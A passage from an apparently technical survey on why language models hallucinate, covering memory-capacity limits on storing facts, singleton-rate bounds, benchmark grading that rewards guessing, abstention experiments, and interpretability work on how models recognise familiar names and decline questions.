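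### What a fact costs

Their main theorem gives the smallest number of bits per fact that a model needs for a given quality of scores. It applies when there are many facts but they make up a tiny share of all plausible claims. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on falsehoods. The minimum is the smallest value of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

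among all pairs of distributions that meet the chosen limits on error. The sum runs over the possible scores x. The divergence is zero if facts and falsehoods get the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart.

A filter that only accepts or rejects claims shows where the formula comes from. Suppose we have a numbered list of random filters, each of which accepts a random fraction q of all claims. Each filter accepts all n facts with probability qⁿ, so we have to search about 1/qⁿ filters to find one that does. If everyone has the list, we only need to store that filter's number, which takes n log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact. The KL divergence gives the same result, because facts are always accepted and falsehoods are accepted with probability q.

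The theorem also states that no method can do better, and that some method comes as close to the minimum as we like.

### One score for the facts and some of the falsehoods

To find the best scores, Guo and Li used log-loss, a standard training penalty. The penalty is −ln x for a fact with a score of x, and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood with that score. A score of 0.95 therefore carries a penalty of 0.05 for a fact but 3.0 for a falsehood. The penalty for giving a fact a score of zero is infinite, so the model can't simply forget some facts completely.

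Let ε_K and ε_N be the average penalties allowed on facts and falsehoods. If these limits are tight enough that the model needs some memory, there is exactly one best solution:

- Every fact gets the same score, x\* = e^(−ε_K).
- A fraction q = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x\*)) of the falsehoods gets the score x\* as well.
- All other falsehoods get a score of zero.

The memory required is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, where q is the share of falsehoods that pass for facts, so each extra bit halves q. With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. At that rate, about a million out of a billion plausible falsehoods still pass for facts.

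Even a cautious model has no reason to give doubtful claims intermediate scores. When the information in its memory is enough to rule a claim out, the best score for that claim is zero. When that information doesn't distinguish the claim from a fact, the model has no basis for scoring the two differently.

How confident these errors are depends on the balance of the training data. Let λ be the weight of the average penalty on facts relative to the average penalty on falsehoods. For a given q, the total penalty is smallest when

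x\* = λ / (λ + q).

Suppose there are 10,000 facts and a billion falsehoods. If training gives the two groups equal total weight, λ is 1 and the shared score at 10 bits per fact is 99.9%, so the model is almost certain of about a million falsehoods. If training weights the groups by their numbers instead, λ is 0.00001 and the shared score is only about 1%. About 1% of the claims the model accepts are true, which matches that score, so the model is well calibrated and makes no confident errors.

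Limited memory therefore produces confident errors only if training also gives facts much more weight than their share of all plausible claims. Ordinary text probably has a similar imbalance, because people rarely write random falsehoods.

### Why a stricter cut-off doesn't help

At the optimum, a developer can't remove the errors by accepting only claims with high scores, because the accepted falsehoods have exactly the same score as the facts. Any cut-off that excludes one of these falsehoods also excludes every fact.

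A model designed for yes-or-no decisions has more options. If it may reject a fraction ε_K of the facts and accept a fraction ε_N of the falsehoods, the minimum number of bits per fact is

(1 − ε_K) log₂((1 − ε_K)/ε_N) + ε_K log₂(ε_K/(1 − ε_N)).

With 10 bits per fact, a model that rejects 10% of the facts can cut the number of falsehoods it accepts from about a million to about 315,000. To do this, it has to use its memory differently from the start, because randomly rejecting 10% of the claims the log-loss model accepts would still leave about 880,000 falsehoods.

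Whether a model should remember every fact and invent some others depends on how its errors are penalized. Log-loss penalizes forgetting very heavily, while a scoring rule that tolerates some refusals can favour a model that forgets more and invents less.

Guo and Li also write that a useful model needs unlimited memory to avoid all false acceptances. This is true only if the number of plausible claims grows without limit. For example, storing 10,000 facts exactly out of a billion plausible claims takes about 18 bits per fact.

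### Random strings and real ISBNs

Guo and Li first tested the theory on small transformers trained from scratch. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In each training step, a model saw all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, and learned to give the facts high scores and the new strings low ones. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters.

In the 15,145-parameter model, most false strings got low scores, but some scored as high as the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts had similar scores. With less weight on the facts, the scores of both facts and false strings spread out more than the theory predicts.

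To measure efficiency, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the theoretical minimum for a model with the same average penalties. The models' divergence was about 12% above the minimum, although the excess varied with the settings in a follow-up test.

| Facts as a share of all claims | Weight on facts, λ | Bits per fact | Theoretical minimum | Excess |
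|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 12% |
| 0.3% | 4 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 20% |
| 3% | 1 | 1.95 | 1.74 | 12% |
| 3% | 4 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 30% | 1 | 3.86 | 2.75 | 40% |
| 30% | 4 | 2.95 | 2.04 | 45% |

(Guo and Li give 0.3% as the share in their main experiment as well, but 15,145 out of all 26¹⁵ possible strings would be a vastly smaller share.)

These models were much less accurate than the example with 10 bits. In the first row, a minimum of 1.61 bits corresponds to a q of about 33%, so in the ideal solution a third of all false strings would get the same score as the facts. The formula for x\* puts that score at only about 75%. Putting more weight on the facts raises their scores, but more false strings then score as high, and the models also stored less about each fact. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting falsehoods in training.

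The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter to recognize 10,000 numbers, which were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs from the Open Library, an online book catalogue, in others. They made plausible false ISBNs by combining the first four digits of real ones with eight random digits and the correct check digit.

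In all twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Again, some false numbers got scores as high as the real ones, though the scores matched the ideal shape less closely than the small transformers' scores did. The results for real ISBNs were no closer to the minimum than those for random numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

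In one ISBN run, the scores implied 3.44 bits per number. Even an ideal model with that much information would accept about 9% of the false ISBNs.

The experiments couldn't have beaten the minimum, because it is a mathematical limit. They show that ordinary training can come fairly close to it, and that some falsehoods get the same scores as facts. But many different distributions of scores are compatible with a 20% excess, so closeness to the minimum doesn't confirm the exact distribution that the theory predicts.

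### Was the memory really full?

In the theorem, the memory budget is the amount of information about the facts that training put into the weights. This amount can be small even when the weights have plenty of room left, although the word "capacity" suggests that they are full.

For example, storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly would take about 313,000 bits, so the larger adapter, with 208,896 parameters, would have needed to store 1.5 bits per parameter. That is less than the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but the larger adapter stored about 0.17 bits per parameter. The smaller adapter had half as many parameters but stored more in each, about 0.27 bits.

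Guo and Li expected a low figure because an adapter can only make limited changes to a model whose other weights are fixed. The number of exposures may also matter. The adapters were trained on each real number 80 times, compared with 30,000 times for the small transformers, which stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

Guo and Li offer two reasons why large models in general may have little memory for patternless facts. Training methods such as weight decay discourage pure memorization. Grammar, reasoning and other regularities also take up capacity in the same weights, and training favours them because they improve predictions in far more sentences than a single rare fact does.

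The amount of training text adds to the pressure on memory. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.05% of that text. The comparison overstates the shortage, since text is repetitive and compresses well, but the model must still lose much of the detail.

Guo and Li also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. A model with 7.2 million parameters gave grammatical answers but made up nearly all of them. A model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly only about 40% of the time when asked about people who had appeared four times in the training data.

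If each profile contained about 50 bits, like the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's study, the whole set would take 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model could hold only 14 million bits, but the large one could hold 500 million. So the small model may really have been full, while the large one had probably seen those people too few times.

If the weights are full, the developer needs a larger model, but if the facts were too rare in training, repeating them may be enough. Guo and Li suggest further fine-tuning on patternless facts. However, such training can damage the model's recall of facts it has already learned, as happened with the invented cities.

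### From judging claims to answering questions

The theory covers only facts that follow no pattern. A model can often compute whether an arithmetic claim is true, or infer from someone's name which language they probably speak, so it needs to store fewer bits for such claims.

The theory also concerns a model that judges finished claims, but a chatbot usually has to produce an answer. Suppose a model could check every possible answer to a question and choose among those it accepts. With 10 bits per fact, it would accept one wrong answer in 1,024. For a question about a birthday, it would accept about 0.36 wrong answers on average. For a question with 100 million possible answers, such as the remaining digits of an ISBN, it would accept nearly 100,000. By this rough calculation, long identifiers should be much riskier than birthdays. But models generate answers token by token and don't check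 every candidate, so the theorem doesn't give a chatbot's error rate.

### Errors without overlap

The theorem sets a minimum number of bits, which doesn't depend on how the weights represent facts. Guo and Li demonstrate this with a filter that reaches the minimum without any geometric relationship between related facts.

In a simplified version of the filter, a fixed random rule gives each possible claim a vector of n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of facts. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, so there are only p different numbers. The filter stores a single vector y, not all zeros, whose dot product with every fact's vector is zero. Such a vector always exists because its n + 1 entries have to satisfy only n equations.

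To check a claim, the filter computes the dot product of the claim's vector with y and accepts the claim if the result is zero. A falsehood passes with probability 1/p, so with p = 1,021 the filter accepts about 0.1% of falsehoods and uses about 10 bits per fact. Guo and Li note that their version is too inefficient for practical use.

The rule scatters similar claims at random, so the falsehoods that this filter accepts don't resemble the facts. Limited memory alone can therefore cause false acceptances. Geometry doesn't require limited memory, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it in models with enough room for a lookup table.

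The two may still work together in a language model. The theorem limits how many falsehoods a model must accept but doesn't predict which ones. If similar subjects have overlapping keys, the falsehoods it accepts will probably resemble stored facts, such as one person's birthday attributed to someone else with the same surname.

### Putting the list in a document

These limits don't apply to facts that the model can read. A text file can store 10,000 ISBNs exactly in 130,000 digits. If a system retrieves the relevant entry and puts it in the prompt, the model only has to compare the claim with the text. Guo and Li expect retrieval to reduce hallucination because the number of bits in the weights no longer limits accuracy. The trivia results in the curvature experiment are consistent with this.

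Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right entry and the model uses it. If the document doesn't mention the claim and nobody has told the model that the list is complete, the model has to rely on its weights.

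## Asking for a birthday seen once or never

More memory doesn't help a model with a fact that its training text never contained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, which its training text probably contained rarely, if at all. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

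The variety suggests that no single date had most of the probability. Each reply still looked certain, because a bare date carries no hedge.

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain such errors with an argument that applies to any system that learns to imitate text, including one that stores each fact in a separate record. The argument does not refer to keys, weight matrices or embeddings.

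### Using a generator as a judge

The argument compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Suppose we test a model's judgement on a mixture, half of it valid statements as they occur in ordinary text and half errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

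error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that consists of statements above the cut-off and the same share for ordinary text.

Each error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which gives the factor of two. Valid statements below the cut-off lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, the model must give the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in ordinary text. Each valid one gets at most 1/|E|, so together they receive very little of that probability, and most of it goes to errors.

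Suppose that ordinary text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training sample covers only 80 of them. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. A model that has learned the 80 birthdays will misjudge the true statements about the other 20 people, which make up 10% of the test. The rest of the outcome depends on how the model handles those 20 people.

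| Treatment of the 20 unknown birthdays | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability evenly over 365 dates | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Never mentions these people | 20% | none | 0% |
| Settles on one wrong date for each person | 20% | none | 20% |

The theorem requires errors only from the first model, which is not confident in any of them, as measured by token probability. When asked about one unknown person, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, so its output entropy is about 8.5 bits. The third model assigns high probability to its errors, but the theorem does not require them. The bound therefore explains why a pretrained model produces false birthdays, but not why it would be confident in one.

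### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training text, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. If we remove one statement from the text at random, the person it is about will be missing from the rest only when that person appeared exactly once. The share of statements that are about people who appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new.

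Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is a share of statements, not of people. If six of ten statements give Einstein's birthday, two give Curie's, and the other two each give a different local councillor's, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though half the people appear only once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used the singleton rate to bound a language model's errors. The later paper extends the result to questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". With N training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

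error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 statements, the third term is about 90 points, so the bound is useless.

The result holds for any learning algorithm, assuming that the training text has no errors, each fact is written in only one way, and the answers follow no pattern from one person to the next. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher under the same assumptions.

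Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the dataset is, and that developers deliberately remove duplicates.

### Does recall follow frequency?

The theorem uses the number of facts seen once only as a way to estimate how many were never seen, so a model could satisfy it and still remember every fact it saw once. The experiments on capacity showed that real models don't remember them all. Even with spare capacity, they often fail on facts that appeared only a few times. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get frequently repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday or a country's capital.

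Miao and Kearns tested the theory's predictions directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). Kalai and colleagues think the results largely support the link between errors, singletons and calibration. But Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the link varied so much with the type of model, its size and the data that they gave up on estimating fixed coefficients.

Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet few references should be singletons, because authors list their publications on their websites and CVs and other people cite them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors are not statistically necessary and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that a neural network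 is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. So explaining invented references probably does require considering how the weights store facts.

### What calibration permits

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. She can do this without knowing whether it will rain on any given day. Likewise, a calibrated language model that gives ten statements a 90% probability each should be wrong about one of them.

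Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole pieces of information instead of tokens, because a model can word the same fact in many ways. δ is a weaker test, since it uses only one cut-off. Pretraining should make δ small. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the cut-off by a factor close to 1, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the training loss changes at a rate of δ. If δ were large, a slight adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training would not be finished.

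In post-training, developers then teach the model to follow instructions and reward answers that people prefer. This tends to worsen calibration. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning, but matched it much less well afterwards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After preference training, the gap between the models' probability for their chosen option and their accuracy was on average 9.3 percentage points wider than at the previous stage.

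A less calibrated model may make fewer errors, or it may make errors more confidently. In the birthday example, δ is the same for the model that avoids the 20 unknown people and the model that picks a wrong date for each of them.

Giving up calibration is also not enough to avoid errors, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They consider the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another, and true statements are rare, then a model that produces unseen statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that more training data can't eliminate these errors as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. Their assumption fits birthdays well but not sums, because a model can learn the rule for addition.

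### When a guess pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about the 20 unknown people, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's grading of models discourages this. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

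Their remedy is a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, stated in the question. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points with no penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 1 and −0.6 with a penalty of 3. A random birthday loses almost the full penalty every time.

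To see how grading affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues gave four commercial models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores they published with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

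| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost correct answers, so each would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

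The safeguard also roughly indicates what kind of errors these were. Most of the wrong answers changed when the model tried again, as the birthday did. But on 9% to 20% of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer that it judged consistent with its second attempt. Some of these answers will have matched by chance, or the model will have judged them too leniently. The rest are more likely to come from a false association or interference, because a random guess would rarely be the same twice.

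### More recent models

All four of these models date from 2025, and the results for their successors are less complete. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions drawn from January to September 2026. Adding an "I don't know" option lowered overall accuracy for all five but raised accuracy on the questions they answered. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, answered only a small number. That is sensible if the events came after its training data, but it doesn't show how the model responds when asked about an obscure older fact.

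*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. This task requires a model to reject the options it is shown, which is easier than noticing a gap in its recall.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it will abstain from answering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores models on factual questions and deducts points for wrong answers. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are more capable overall. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 got 32% of a set of specialist questions wrong and never declined to answer.

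These figures are for models without search. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, models score close to 100% once they can use tools.

### Telling a model the stakes

If grading is the problem, a model that is told the penalty should adjust. The four commercial models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

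Moon found even less adjustment in small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one.

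Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. So whether these models abstained depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the odds.

This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' claim, which is about what developers select for over many rounds of training and testing. But it does mean that adding a stated penalty to existing tests won't produce good judgement by itself. A fair test of the claim would be to train the same model twice, once with credit for abstaining and once without. Moon took a step towards this by training one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, but the model did not respond consistently to thresholds that weren't in its training examples.

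### Are the errors unavoidable?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator, which answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, so it is consistent with the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

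Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, considers that answer inadequate. He agrees that a model can correct false memories of its training data, and he criticizes an earlier proof of inevitability partly because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. But he argues that an intelligent system must also generalize beyond its training data. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, we expect it to work out 1 × 2. In an open world, where the future may not resemble the past, some of these inferences will fail, and a second model trained to catch the failures would have to generalize too.

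The two positions mostly concern different kinds of facts. A birthday can't be inferred, so a model that abstains loses only the occasional lucky guess. Xu's objection is stronger for questions like which language Raul speaks, where the same inference gives a good answer about French but a bad one about Java. A model that refused every such inference would be safe but not very useful.

Abstention is also difficult in practice. Guo and Li's theorem implies that a model with limited memory can mistake falsehoods for facts even if its training text contained every fact. A model can also abstain at the right times only if its hidden states distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it has not.

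## Recognising a name without knowing the facts

In some models, hidden states distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one direction in these states that is active mostly on names the model can recall facts about, and another that is active mostly on names it can't. By changing how strongly these directions were active, they could make a model decline a question it would have answered, or invent an answer to one it would have declined. But the directions reflect whether the model knows the name rather than each fact about it, so a model that recognises a name may answer even when it doesn't know the fact the question asks for.

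### Unmixing a hidden state

A hidden state holds many features in superposition, so its individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

The directions dᵢ and the constant b are the same for every input, while the activations aᵢ vary and are nearly all zero. Training penalizes the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of activations above zero. There can be many more directions than the hidden state has dimensions because only a few are active at once. Researchers label a direction by reading the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation. They test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, and check whether the output changes as they would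 expect from the label.

### Yellow Submarine and Turquoise Submarine

Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, then repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models about each one's attributes. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

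They scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked directions by the lowest of the four scores, so a direction that separated known from unknown names only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name direction, while "Turquoise Submarine", the invented player Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name direction.

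Neither direction is fully reliable. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name direction was active on 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the known-name direction was active on 6% to 22%. New songs often have titles that are made of ordinary words or shared with older songs, which may explain some of the errors.

Famous names are easier to predict, so the directions might just reflect how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation. That is weaker evidence than it seems for the known-name direction, which was active on only 0.6% of tokens in the smaller Gemma. If we treat that direction as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens that activated it were on average nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-name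 direction in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability probably doesn't explain it.

### Making a model decline or invent

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma, which Google had trained to decline some questions, and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name direction. Strengthening the known-name direction made it decline slightly fewer than without steering, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

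These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they may have had effects that never occur in normal use. For example, a very strong push made the model write about a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart" when asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it. With a moderate push it declined to answer, and with no push it stated that Barnhorst was born in Berlin. In another test, the researchers used no push and instead altered every matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write along the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far less often, which is better evidence that it normally uses this direction.

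The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The model therefore seems to learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and post-training seems to connect that distinction to declining to answer.

The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. In Llama, strengthening the known-name direction did not reduce refusals. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

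### Less attention to unfamiliar names

Recognition may also affect recall. In the three-step account of recall described earlier, attention heads in later layers extract the attribute from the subject's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promoted tokens including "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

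These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering a name's hidden state changes the key that each head computes from it, which can change how much the head attends to the name. Strengthening the unknown-name direction reduced attention to the name, even when the name was known, and strengthening the known-name direction increased it.

The researchers compared each direction with ten random ones from the same autoencoder to check whether any large change would have the same effect. In the smaller Gemma, the known-name direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random directions, and the unknown-name direction lowered it significantly more than nine. In the larger Gemma, the top unknown-name direction passed only one of the ten comparisons, although the second-best passed nine. The mechanism has reasonable support, but it may not work through a single direction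 in every model.

If a head attends less to an unfamiliar name, the answer has to depend more on the rest of the question. The model might then give a typical birthplace for a basketball player. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They built a version of the model that replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million interpretable features, most of them inactive at any time. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features activate or inhibit which others, and test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

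"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes declining as the model's default. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active unless something suppresses them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features associated with familiar names suppress them, and the model answers. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model declines because the "can't answer" features stay active.

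1. The features for declining become active for both questions.
2. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known entities. The name Michael Batkin does not.
3. The known-entity features inhibit the features for declining, so the model can answer the question about Jordan with the sport it recalls.
4. Nothing inhibits them for Batkin, and the model declines.

This works well as long as the model can recall facts about the names it recognises. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is well known, but the model apparently could not recall his papers. When it was asked to name one, recognising his name suppressed its tendency to decline, and it gave a paper he did not write.

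This example, with invented numbers, treats the decision to answer separately from the choice of answer. Suppose a model can either decline or give one of ten answers. Declining starts with a logit of 4, which falls by 8 if the model recognizes the name. Each answer starts with a logit of 0, and recalling the fact raises the correct answer's logit by 6.

| Subject | Name recognized | Fact recalled | Chance of declining | Chance of the top answer |
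|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | No | No | 85% | 1.5% |
| Michael Jordan | Yes | Yes | Under 0.01% | 98% |
| The researcher | Yes | No | 0.2% | 10% |

In the last row, the model is almost certain to give an answer, but no single answer has a probability above 10%. Recognition alone therefore produces a wrong answer that is worded confidently but has a low token probability. A wrong paper gets a high probability only if something else favours it, such as a false association or interference from a famous paper in the same field.

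The same mistake could occur in a program that stores exact records and keeps a separate list of the people they cover. If the program answers whenever a name is on the list, and fills in the most common value when the record lacks the requested field, it will give confident false answers even though no two records overlap. A faulty check of what is known can therefore cause errors however the facts are stored.

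### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They present these examples as proof that a mechanism exists, so the Karpathy case doesn't show how many of the model's errors arise this way.

The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one name more than another, which is the step that Ferrando and colleagues propose for Gemma. Wherever the replacement differs from the original model, the graph contains an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The account also doesn't explain how familiar a name must be to suppress the default, or why recognition is not tied more closely to the fact in question.

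The model's tendency to decline depends on more than what it knows. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a Haiku model role-playing as a child. The role made a feature for "I don't know" more active, although the model knew the answer outside the role.

### Models that answer by default

Not every model declines to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in their training data and 488 about events after the data's cutoff date.

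Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all mentioned a year. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for best actor, which went to Rod Steiger. The date, rather than ignorance alone, seems to have triggered its refusals.

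Token probability gave little warning. Correct answers averaged about 90% per token and incorrect ones about 86%, with a large overlap, and the five most confident wrong answers averaged about 95%. (These averages cover the whole reply, much of which can be routine wording.)

Kazei also steered Qwen towards declining to answer. Strong steering made all 30 wrong answers tested begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers tested stayed correct. The direction seems to control how a reply begins and to have little effect on which facts are available to the model.

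Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. During post-training, Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

The models also differed in how well their hidden states predicted errors. Kazei trained linear classifiers to predict from the hidden state just before the answer whether it would be correct, then compared them with classifiers given only the question. On PopQA, using the hidden state raised the classifiers' accuracy by 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Qwen's hidden states may therefore contain little additional information about whether an answer will be correct, at least in a form that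 a linear classifier can detect. Llama's do contain this information, so its unhedged errors look more like a failure to use or report it. Kazei's paper is a single-author preprint, and larger models may behave differently.

Ferrando and colleagues had found a partial signal of this kind in an older Gemma chat model. One direction, which also responds to news reports about undisclosed or unknown causes, tended to be more active before wrong answers. When a wrong answer was compared with a correct one, the direction was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The model had still answered all of these questions.

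### Errors on facts the model can recall

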